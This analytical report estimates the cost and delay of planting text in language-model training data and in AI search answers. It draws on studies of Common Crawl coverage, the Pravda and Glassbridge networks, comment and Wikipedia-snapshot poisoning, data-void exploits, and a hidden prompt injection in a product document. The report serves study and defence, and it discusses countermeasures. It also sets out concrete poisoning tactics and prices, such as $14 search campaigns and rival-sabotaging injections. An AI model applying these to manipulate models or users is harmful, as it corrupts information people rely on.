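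Free hosting doesn't avoid the problem, because sites on a platform such as Wix or Weebly usually share the platform's domain and therefore its limit. The same December count includes 282,000 pages from wixsite.com, spread across more than 84,000 sites, an average of 3.3 pages each. Weebly's sites averaged 4.2 pages, Substack's 6.5 and Blogspot's 79. Many of these sites are tiny, so the averages partly reflect how little their owners write.

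Popular sites aren't necessarily covered in full either. The same crawl saved about 270,000 pages from YouTube and 200,000 from Amazon, a tiny fraction of each site. Common Crawl says highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because its crawler respects owners' restrictions and avoids overloading their servers.

### How likely a crawl is to reach a site at all

Common Crawl's engineers have tried to estimate their coverage from the archive alone. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, compare the web to an urn of numbered balls. In each round the crawler draws a fraction c of the balls, and then a fraction α of all the balls stays in the urn while new ones replace the rest. If two crawls are t rounds apart, the share of the first that reappears in the second should be

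c × α^t

A high overlap between neighbouring crawls means good coverage, and a rapid fall in overlap over time means the web is changing quickly. A second formula uses the same two numbers to predict how many different domains a series of crawls will find in total. The researchers fitted both formulas to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, and the results disagreed, so the crawler could not have been treating all domains alike.

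Splitting the domains in the urn model into two groups removed most of the disagreement. About 40% of domains form a stable core that every crawl reaches, and the others appear in some crawls but not all. Paris and colleagues estimate coverage at about 0.78 per crawl. A domain with a 78% chance of appearing in each crawl has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of two crawls, and a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of three.

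A campaign should expect worse odds than these for a new site. The odds apply to domains already eligible for crawling. The formulas also still give different results, which suggests that some domains in the changing group are much easier to find than others. A new site with few links is probably one of the harder ones to find. A domain also counts as covered if the crawler saves just one of its pages, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how much of a site is collected.

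The nearest comparable figure for individual pages comes from a different crawler. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) examines 15 crawls of German university sites between 2013 and 2021, and estimates that each crawl saved about 46% of the pages it could have reached. This too is likely to be higher than a new site's share, because university sites are old and have many incoming links.

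### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to fill the web with planted text is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises a March 2025 investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators.

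Other counts are similar. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated at least 3 million articles a year. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, built a public dashboard of the network with the Finnish company CheckFirst, and DFRLab's *The Pravda network* reports more than 3.7 million articles in total. Much of the output is recycled, so the number of distinct documents may be far lower. NewsGuard also found that chatbots often repeated the network's claims, but chatbots can pick up claims through live search without having been trained on them.

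DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site to see how much of this text had reached training data. The whole archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026).

The site had been adding pages since 2023, so the crawler collected very few of them for the first year or more. DFRLab gives two likely reasons for the later increase: the site's settings admit crawlers and offer them a sitemap, and the domain probably rose in the crawler's ranking. DFRLab and CheckFirst had separately found that Wikipedia articles cited the network's sites. Because Wikipedia is so central, its links would put those sites fewer links away from much of the web. This may have contributed to the increase, although the audit didn't test it.

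Even then, the crawler saved only part of the site. DFRLab estimated the site's page count from its sitemap, and that count grew much faster than the number of pages in the archive. The 40,000 pages come from one of roughly 150 sites, so they can't be compared with the whole network's annual output to calculate an inclusion rate.

By the earlier estimates, the 40,000 documents would be more than enough to change the answer to a narrow question if they all addressed it. But they cover several years of news, so far fewer must be about any one claim. DFRLab's audit doesn't establish its claim that the material will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit found the pages before developers had filtered them, and DFRLab supports its concern with the 250-document result, which was about secret triggers rather than opinions.

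### What a model could and could not reproduce

DFRLab also tested whether a finished model would reproduce archived propaganda, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The researchers chose the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because a base model continues a text without the restrictions that post-training adds. The test couldn't work for Pravda, since the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later, so the researchers used older material from other operations.

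| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced it almost word for word |
| RRN, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Reproduced nothing |
| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages without article text | Reproduced nothing |
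| Press release on a Glassbridge site, March 2023 | Readable text | Reproduced it almost word for word |

DFRLab thinks the 17 copies probably explain why the model had memorised the RT article. Repetition does help models memorise text, but Meta removes duplicates before training, which should have reduced 17 identical copies to one. Other websites may have carried the same article, which could also explain it. The comparison is between only one article and one website, so it can't separate these possible causes.

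The RRN result also has more than one possible explanation. DFRLab takes it as proof that a site can be in Common Crawl without ending up in a model. That is true in general, and Meta's filters may well have removed the site. But a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. The experiments with planted text measured changes in the probabilities a model assigned, not whether it had memorised the documents, and such changes could have gone unnoticed here.

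Ten thousand archived pages left no trace that this test could detect, but a single article from a well-known broadcaster left one. Paying for more pages on an obscure site may achieve less than getting one article onto a site that crawlers visit often and other sites copy.

### Pages that arrive empty

In 2024, Google's threat researchers described Glassbridge as a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Glassbridge wasted its money even though Common Crawl had saved many of its pages. Every page that DFRLab checked lacked the article text.

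The cause was the design of the sites. When a reader opens such a page, the server sends an almost blank document containing a JavaScript program, which the browser runs to fetch and display the article. Common Crawl's crawler stores the document but doesn't run the program, so it saves a page with no article. Automatically placed advertisements are missing from the archive for the same reason.

These pages count as captures in Common Crawl's index, so anyone who measures a campaign by its number of archived addresses would overestimate its success. In the cost formula, their inclusion rate is zero, no matter how many the crawler saves.

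The same network's paid press releases didn't need JavaScript, and their text did reach the archive. One advertised a documentary about the Iraq War by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Llama reproduced this press release almost word for word and reliably completed the film's title. It could also supply phone numbers and web addresses from the announcements of firms linked to the network. A commercial release service had also distributed the documentary's announcement, so Llama may have learned it from copies elsewhere. Either way, a large model can memorise text from a press release that costs a few hundred dollars.

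### From publication to release

Planted text also has to arrive in time. The delay has several parts, and the first is the least predictable.

| Stage | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to first capture | Days or weeks, on a site that crawlers visit often | Over a year, as for most of Pravda's English site |
| Capture to publication of the crawl | 4 days | 17 days |
| Published crawl to training cutoff | Almost none, if the developer uses the latest crawl | A year or more, if the page just misses one model's cutoff and waits for the next |
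| Cutoff to release of the model | About 3 months | About 7 months |

The second row uses the August 2026 crawl, which ran from 7 to 20 August and came out on 24 August. In the last row, the short delay is for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the long one is for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with knowledge up to December 2023.

A page on an established site could therefore influence a new model about four months after publication, while a page on a new site could easily take two years. A company that launches a kettle in spring can't expect help from training data by Christmas unless it publishes somewhere crawlers already visit. A political campaign would have to start publishing well before the election, perhaps before the candidates are known.

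The delay also raises the cost. If the crawler takes 18 months to find a site, the campaign pays for two years of hosting and domain registration, or $144 per site instead of $72.

### Text that outlives its page

Common Crawl says its archive files are immutable once written, and developers use old crawls as well as new ones. A planted page can therefore stay available for training long after its author or a court has taken it off the web, and so can a correction, a retracted article or an honest review on a site that has since closed. In the study of German university sites, about 27% of addresses disappeared each year, so half were gone after 2.2 years. An archive that covers a decade must contain much text that no longer exists anywhere else.

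Publishers object to this permanence. Common Crawl keeps a public list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. In autumn 2025 it denied an accusation in *The Atlantic* that it had lied to publishers about its activities.

The permanence of a snapshot matters most on sites where moderators remove false text quickly, and Wikipedia is the main example. Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from snapshots that its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes at regular intervals. If a snapshot copies an article while it contains a false edit, the false version stays in that snapshot even if an editor corrects the live article minutes later.

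Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could have got a false edit into the snapshot for about 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The snapshot procedure was regular enough that an attacker could predict when an article would be copied, and the researchers compared this timing with how quickly editors had reversed bad edits in 2021 and 2022. In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The smaller editions were often more exposed because their snapshots were more predictable.

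The researchers altered no articles and worked only from public records. They expected limits on editing and bans on offending accounts to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again.

The figure is less alarming for the kind of campaign considered here, because Wikipedia has at most a handful of articles about any one kettle, company or politician, so successful edits add only a few documents. The smallest doses that changed an answer in pretraining were equivalent to about 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each. Wikipedia edits would come closer to that amount only if a developer repeated Wikipedia many times in the training corpus. Wikipedia's share of training text has also shrunk, from over 75% of the words for BERT, a language model from 2018, to 1.5% of the Pile, a later public corpus.

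Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a full day, which they calculated would protect about 89.5% of them. Or it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in that time. They estimated that editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the second defence would remove most of the vandalism that now gets through. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either defence. Its 6.5% figure applies to the procedure used in 2022 and may not hold for today's snapshots.

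### Crawlers that site owners turn away

AI companies' own crawlers are harder to study than Common Crawl's, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how their crawlers rank sites or how many pages they take from each. GPTBot or ClaudeBot may collect pages that Common Crawl misses, so an inclusion rate measured on Common Crawl alone could be too low for those companies' models, or too high if their crawlers are more selective.

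Site owners have more ways to refuse all these crawlers than they used to. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for a large share of the world's sites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on domains new to its service. Owners can also block crawlers with robots.txt. Common Crawl says that many search marketers block its crawler unknowingly and so keep their own clients out of AI systems.

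A newspaper that blocks crawlers today keeps only its new articles out of crawl data, because older crawls still contain its earlier ones. Blocking should therefore have the strongest effect on recent subjects, where planted text already faces the least competition.

Blocking crawlers probably also changes the balance between planted text and other text. Publishers who sell their writing have a reason to block crawlers, while anyone who wants to influence a model will let them in. Suppose that 5,000 pages favour each of two brands, and that blocking removes half the pages on both sides. Under the proportional rule, the number of planted documents needed to give one brand a 75% probability falls from 10,000 to 5,000. It falls further if the blocked pages are mostly independent reviews that criticise that brand.

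A 2025 conference paper cited by Common Crawl found that leaving out sites that refuse crawlers made almost no difference to models' general knowledge. That makes sense, because thousands of other sites repeat a well-known fact. The finding is weaker evidence about topics such as a local politician or a new appliance, because two or three professional publications may hold most of the reliable text on them.

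Common Crawl reports that its October 2025 crawl had 2.61 billion pages from 38.5 million domains. Its August 2026 crawl had 18% fewer pages and 14% fewer domains. Blocking could be part of the reason, but the foundation's announcements don't include a cause, and the size of its crawls has always varied with its choice of addresses and with technical problems. A smaller crawl has room for fewer planted pages and fewer honest ones, so the decline matters to a campaign only if it removes a larger share of one kind than of the other.

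## How much text is lost in filtering

In an analysis called HalfLife, Graf and colleagues followed planted text through extraction and filtering, the steps after the crawl. They tested comments and automatically placed advertisements as ways to put text on other people's pages.

### Comments on other people's pages

The 0.13% inclusion rate used earlier for comments comes from HalfLife. Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system, to find how many pages carry comments. They then replaced real comments in saved pages with planted questions and answers, about 50 tokens long on average, and processed the pages as a developer would, using the public filters for Dolma 3, the corpus that Ettinger and colleagues built for the open model Olmo 3.

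| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules about its form | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages. The paper's introduction puts the share that gets through the whole chain at 0.15% rather than 0.13%, without explaining the difference. This hardly affects the cost, since getting 250 comments into the corpus takes about 190,000 attempts at 0.13% and 167,000 at 0.15%.

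Both figures are probably too low. HalfLife assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, but many sites accept comments only from people with an account. In a larger count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people comment without an account. If the attacker can't post on the other pages, the inclusion rate falls to 0.03%.

Comments are also short, so 250 of them contain only 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the backdoor result. The next table shows how many pages a campaign would have to try, counting comments either as documents or by tokens.

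| Target | Comments needed | Pages to try at 0.13% | Pages to try at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor result, one comment per document | 250 | 190,000 | 820,000 |
| Lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' largest model, by tokens | 10,400 | 7.8 million | 34 million |
| 200,000 documents, one comment per document | 200,000 | 150 million | 660 million |
| 200,000 documents of 500 tokens, by tokens | 2 million | 1.5 billion | 6.6 billion |

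At a tenth of a cent per page, 150 million attempts would cost $150,000. The last figure in the table is about three times the number of pages in the August 2026 crawl. Comments could supply enough text for a narrow question about a little-known product, but not for a claim that needs a fixed share of a large corpus.

### Filters judge the whole page

The filters don't seem to distinguish planted comments from original ones. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. A filter scores the whole document, and a 50-token comment is usually a small part of it. Most planted comments are lost because the filters remove the pages they are on.

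That probably explains why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived. These filters also do not check facts, and one comment that passed all of them claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers posted comments only on test sites they ran. They acknowledge that real sites may use spam controls that are invisible in a page's code. If such controls stopped nine comments in ten, a campaign would need ten times as many attempts. Moderators also delete comments after they appear. Dolma 3's developers kept only the most recent of several nearly identical copies of a page, so a comment that a moderator removes between two crawls may be missing from the corpus even though the first crawl saved it.

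HalfLife also leaves out part of the crawling problem because its pages come from a past crawl. A new comment enters the archive only if the crawler returns to the page, which takes years for many pages.

The loss from filtering for English may be smaller for commercial models. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl count as English, almost exactly the share that passed HalfLife's English filter. The filter was therefore mostly removing pages in other languages. The developer of a multilingual model would want many of those pages, and *FineWeb2* is itself a corpus made from them. Without the English filter, HalfLife's estimate would be 0.33%. Graf and colleagues add that planted text may more easily dominate in languages with little text online.

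The estimate is a product of five measured rates, so errors in them compound. If each rate were 1.5 times too high, the estimate would be 7.6 times too high. For developers whose filters resemble Dolma 3's, the 0.13% is best read as a range from a few hundredths to a few tenths of a percent.

### Pages on the publisher's own site

None of these figures is the inclusion rate for a website the campaign owns. An owner can write on every page, so the 3.4% does not apply. Extraction programs target a page's main text, so an article is more likely to survive than a comment below it. The filters then run on a page the campaign wrote, rather than on whatever page accepted its comment.

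The closest evidence for such a site is the share of crawled pages that developers keep. The last column of the table is an estimate for an English page with no near-copies elsewhere.

| Corpus | Starting material | Kept | Share kept | Estimate for a distinct English page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, final training mix | 252.6 billion pages | 3.15 billion pages | 1.2% | 12% |
| *DCLM-baseline* | About 200 billion pages | 3 billion pages | 1.5% | 4% |
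| Beam, general English pages | 100.8 trillion tokens | 6.7 trillion tokens | 6.6% | 14% |

The raw share of documents kept for Dolma 3 is misleadingly low because its pages come from 104 crawls, and a page saved ten times counts ten times. Ettinger and colleagues kept 38.7 billion documents after applying rules and an English filter. Two thirds of those were exact copies, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the documents they started with. They used about a third of those 9.7 billion in the final mix.

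If 40% of the original pages were in English, about 38% of the English ones passed the rules. Multiplying this by the third that reached the final mix gives 12%, assuming that pages with many copies pass the rules as often as others.

The same correction for copies would be wrong for *DCLM-baseline*, another public corpus. *FLUX* (2026) reports that the DCLM method extracts 40 billion tokens from the December 2025 crawl. At the corpus's average of about 1,300 tokens per document, that is 30 million documents, or 1.5% of a crawl of two billion pages. The share of pages kept is as low in this one crawl as in the whole corpus, so repeated captures can't be the main reason it is low. Correcting only for language brings the share to about 4%. The method *FLUX* proposes kept 50 billion tokens from the same crawl, which would raise the estimate to about 5%.

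The company Reflection released the model Beam in November 2026 and describes its own filters in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It started with 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers, and 97 billion remained after it removed exact copies. In the general English part, removing near-copies cut 100.8 trillion tokens to 47 trillion. Rules then reduced that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality filter left 6.7 trillion, or 14% of the 47 trillion. That is a share of tokens, so it matches the share of pages only if the filters treat long and short pages alike.

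A reasonable round figure for the inclusion rate of an ordinary English page that a crawler has saved is 10%. The rate could be higher for a planted article, because much of what the filters remove isn't articles. Length rules alone removed 40% of Dolma 3's starting pages, and symbol rules removed another 22%. The survival rates for machine-generated pages in *Anti-AI in the Wild* would give an inclusion rate between 6% and 30% if a developer used a third of the pages that passed its filters, as Dolma 3's developer did.

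These percentages are shares of the pages already in the crawl. Each distinct page saved from a cheap new site over a year of crawls would cost an estimated 42 cents. If 10% of those pages pass the filters, each included document would cost $4.20, with a range from $1.40 if 30% pass to $10.50 if 4% pass. At the 10% rate, a thousand documents would cost about $4,200 and ten thousand would cost about $42,000.

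At $4.20, a page is still cheaper than the same amount of text in comments, which cost $7.70 by the earlier estimate. The comments would cost about $34 if they could be posted only on pages that don't require an account.

### How much developers' filters differ

The developers' choice of quality filter can change the inclusion rate by a factor of ten or more. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, made mainly by filtering with rules and removing duplicates. Using a classifier to select educational text leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the corpus.

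Reflection tested the educational classifier, the DCLM classifier and its own on a small set of pages it had chosen to be difficult. It measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, where guessing would score 50%. The DCLM classifier scored 65%, the educational one 52% and Reflection's own 91%. The comparison favours Reflection, which designed both the test and its own classifier around the same idea of quality. But it still suggests that a page's score from a public filter is a poor guide to how a company's private filter will treat it.

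Developers also disagree about how widely to remove copies. FineWeb's developers first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved their test models. In one of the oldest crawls, the text that survived was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore removed copies only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens before the last filters. In a corpus like this, a page that stays online unchanged can appear once for every crawl that saves it. Dolma 3's developers would keep one copy, though they may repeat it later if it scores well.

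Filters remove competing evidence too. If honest and planted pages survive at the same rate, filtering doesn't change how many pages a campaign must publish to outweigh the opposition. For example, if 5,000 pages on the web oppose a claim and 10% of them survive, the campaign needs 500 surviving pages to match them, so it must also get 5,000 of its own pages crawled. Filtering increases the number of pages required most for little-known subjects, where a minimum number must survive however little opposition there is.

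The share of text that survives filtering varies by subject, however. After removing near-copies, Reflection kept 57% of the tokens on science and technical subjects, compared with 14% of general English text. So even if the web held as many pages about kettles as about physics, a false claim about physics would compete with more text in the training data than a false claim about a kettle.

### Why advertisements fail

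Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed advertisements add no training text. They examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, 7% were impossible to classify, and 0.15% held image banners without readable text.

The researchers also loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that, unlike Common Crawl's, runs the pages' programs. Most advertising slots then filled, but 76% of all slots held a separate frame, whose contents are not part of the page's text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two thirds of that text was links that Google generates when a slot has no advertisement, and the rest was stray program code.

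The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, because the site's owner publishes them as ordinary page text.

### Pages that a model rewrites

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They planted four kinds of text, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every paragraph, and checked what was left.

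| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Opinion that one brand or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Secret trigger for harmful replies | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question | 1.0% |

A rewriting program preserves a page's meaning, so it usually preserves a plain claim. But triggers and gibberish depend on exact characters, which rewriting destroys. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, a campaign would need about 1.5 times as many documents to plant an opinion, and 80 to 100 times as many to plant gibberish.

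Rewriting could weaken planted opinions more than the 65.3% figure implies. Only 34.3% of the rewritten documents kept the claim in its question-and-answer form, and the training experiments gave weak evidence that claims in such formats survive instruction tuning better. But developers often train on both the original page and the rewritten one, in which case the planted claim would appear in two different wordings and an average of 1.65 times instead of once.

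### What defences would do to the cost

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare snapshots of a page to see whether new comments have appeared. Site owners could also require accounts, limit how often people post, or moderate more.

The paper doesn't estimate what these changes would cost a campaign. The table gives rough estimates, starting from $3.40 for an included comment and $4.20 for an included page on the campaign's own site. The $3.40 figure assumes that the campaign can comment only on pages that don't require an account.

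| Defence | Cost per included comment | Cost per included page on an own site |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.40 | $4.20 |
| Remove all comments | No comment gets in | $4.20 |
| Keep one in ten of the comments that now pass | $34 | $4.20 |
| Halve the weight of pages with open comment forms | $6.80 | $4.20 |
| Drop pages where new comments have appeared | Up to about $10 | $4.20 |
| Require accounts on all WordPress sites | About $16 | $4.20 |
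| Train only on rewritten pages | $5.20 | $6.40 |

Removing all comments is the simplest defence, but it would also remove useful text. Buyers often complain about a printer in the comments below a favourable review, so deleting comments may remove evidence against the printer and help a manufacturer that publishes praise on its own website. A separate filter for comments would keep some of the complaints, but it would have to tell genuine complaints from planted ones.

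HalfLife reports that fewer than 1% of crawled pages have an open comment form, so developers would lose little text even if they dropped all of these pages. A campaign could then use only sites that require an account, and HalfLife doesn't estimate what accounts would cost.

Comparing snapshots works only for pages that a crawler has saved before. About a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to the archive, so a developer would have nothing to compare them with. If the defence removed planted comments from all the other pages, the cost per included comment would triple. The defence would also flag every page with a busy, honest discussion, which is perhaps why Graf and colleagues propose treating such pages as higher risk rather than deleting them.

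WordPress, a program for running blogs and other websites, appears on 85% of the pages with comments and accounts for nearly four fifths of the open forms. A change to its default settings could therefore have more effect than thousands of separate decisions by site owners, if the owners kept the new settings.

Of these measures, only rewriting raises the cost of publishing on a site that the campaign owns, which is already the cheaper source of text. Developers could extend the weighting by origin to new and little-known sites. Giving their pages a tenth of the normal weight would raise the cost per included page from $4.20 to $42, but it would reduce the weight of an honest new kettle maker's pages just as much. Dolma 3's developers made little use of origin at this stage. Their filters on web addresses removed only 0.9% of the starting pages.

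## Live web search as a cheaper route to the same answer

Getting a thousand pages about a new kettle into a training corpus costs about $4,200 by the estimates so far, and the pages take months to reach a model. With live search, a chatbot looks up perhaps a dozen pages for a question, so a single planted page can make up a noticeable part of what it reads.

### An invented concept, cited within a week

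*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly new posts reach the answers of ten chatbots with built-in search. Four of them (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve the English-language web, and six are Chinese. The researchers first asked each chatbot 120 questions to see which sites it cites. Each chatbot averaged between 6.5 and 52 citations per question, and 20 domains supplied between a fifth and 71% of each chatbot's total. Many of those sites let anyone open an account and post.

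In April 2026 the researchers published 27 articles on nine such sites, one per site on each of three topics: a made-up concept, an opinion about technology and an invented product. Each article contained markers (phrases or figures that appeared nowhere else) so the researchers could recognise their material even in an answer without a link.

| Topic | Chatbots that cited an article within seven days | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated a marker |
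|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

All four English-web chatbots cited the concept, but only one of them, Perplexity, cited the opinion articles, and none cited the product. The last two columns look better than the overall result because they leave out chatbots that never cited the topic and count the others only from their first citation. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

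A chatbot can cite a claim without adopting it. After first citing the concept, Perplexity linked to the articles in 37% of its answers and never repeated a marker. ChatGPT linked to them in 35% and repeated a marker in 10%.

Southern (2026) says in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a news report on the study, that the other topics mostly failed. That is true of the three-topic test, but Liu and colleagues also tried ten more invented topics, including products, foods and places, with three posts on each. Nine of the ten drew at least one citation or marker, and the typical topic was cited by five of the ten chatbots. The first product may therefore have failed for reasons specific to it. Only the opinion topic, out of all 13, had much existing coverage, so these tests give little evidence of how well the search route works against competing text.

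The choice of site mattered a lot. The researchers wrote five pairs of matched articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that the chatbots often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts to produce one, and a WordPress site the researchers hosted themselves had none a week after 40 posts. A campaign's own website is the cheapest source of training text, but it may be a poor place to publish for search.

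### One page for each data void

A page on an unknown site can still get into a model's answer if nothing else answers the question. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented claims for 56 data voids and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page, or material from it, appeared in 31% of the 504 answers.

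| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, which the researchers submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sceptical questions made warnings more common but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the planted content, 40 expressed some doubt about it.

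The questions all contained the planted idea, often in its own invented wording, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones". They simulate a user who has already heard the phrase and wants to know more. A kettle maker, though, wants its kettle to come up when someone asks for a good kettle, which is much harder because many pages already answer that question. One of the 56 pages attached its claim to a heavily covered news story, and it appeared in only one of nine answers.

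### Thirteen words in an existing discussion

For ordinary shopping questions, it may be easier to add text to a page that search engines already return. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) studies this approach on deep-research agents, programs that run many searches on a question and write a report from the results. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel a particular service or where to eat in a particular city. Within nearly every group, the same Reddit threads or videos kept coming up, however the question was worded.

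They then simulated a planted comment without posting anything on the real web. Whenever an agent's search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words to the short extract the agent received. The added words praised an invented restaurant, company or product.

With the agent Co-STORM, the search returned the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs named the invented item, for an overall success rate of 30.7%. Across the three agents, 38% to 51% of reports named the item when the search had returned the page. These figures are easy to mistake for overall success rates.

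The simulation always puts the planted words in the extract, which is usually only about 25 words long. A real comment might be far down a thread and never get quoted. In another test, the researchers added the text to the end of complete threads, where it made up at most 4% of the words. Even so, 30–53% of the reports written from those threads named the item. The researchers couldn't run either test on commercial agents without posting on the real web. Those agents' exposure varies widely. Pages that users write made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent.

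*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence both systems. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). Google can demote a page that breaks these policies, but it does not moderate what people post on Reddit.

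### Earbuds that no model recommended from memory

*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) shows how much retrieved text can matter for a little-known product. Without any documents, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended one pair of Edifier earbuds in 100 attempts each. When given 40 documents about earbuds from nine brands, four of them about Edifier, GPT-4o-mini included the pair in its top two choices 17% of the time and Haiku 14%. Two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, did so 26% and 54% of the time, but Paeng did not test them without documents.

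Paeng next hid a prompt injection, an instruction addressed to the model, in one of the four Edifier documents.

| Version of the one document | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 14% | 26% | 54% |
| Persuasive wording, no hidden instruction | 24% | 37% | 70% | 66% |
| Hidden instruction only | 40% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Longer text with both | 67% | 48% | 2% | 0% |

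The hidden instruction helped the earbuds with GPT-4o-mini but badly hurt them with the two larger Claude models. The harm extended to the brand's other documents. When Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended the Edifier earbuds 28% of the time, based on the other three documents. It never recommended them when the last version of the altered document was present. A competitor could exploit this by planting a clumsy injection in a document that praises its rival.

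Paeng gave all 40 documents directly to the models, so the experiment didn't test whether a search engine would find them. The results do suggest that a campaign aimed at several chatbots would do better with ordinary persuasive text than with hidden instructions, because instructions that work on one model may backfire on another.

### Cost, delay and removal

The lowest price for the search route is $14, which Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm to promote an imaging technique that doesn't exist. Within 28 minutes the firm had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites, and an hour later ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This result comes from one purchase and one chatbot. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their study, or $19 for each planted page, including the cost of questioning the models.

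| | Live search | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for a little-known subject | $14 to $19 in two studies | About $4,200 for 1,000 included documents |
| Delay | An hour to a few weeks | About four months to two years or more |
| Duration | While the page ranks and the search system keeps it | While people use the model, and perhaps its successors |
| Removal | Block the page or the domain | Retrain the model, or correct the answer in later tuning |

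On these figures, the search route is 200 to 300 times cheaper. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building an online history. The marketing firm already had accounts with past posts, and the most successful pages in the other study were on a six-year-old domain. The training route also has an uncertain result, since instruction tuning may leave only two or three points of the effect.

Influencing live search can cost more than a training campaign over time. Rankings change and competitors publish too, so companies pay firms to monitor the answers and adjust the text. Liu and colleagues found English-language services advertised at $29 to $2,500 a month. At $250 a month, a customer would have spent more than $4,200 after 17 months. A training campaign may also need new pages, but its old ones stay in the archives at no further cost.

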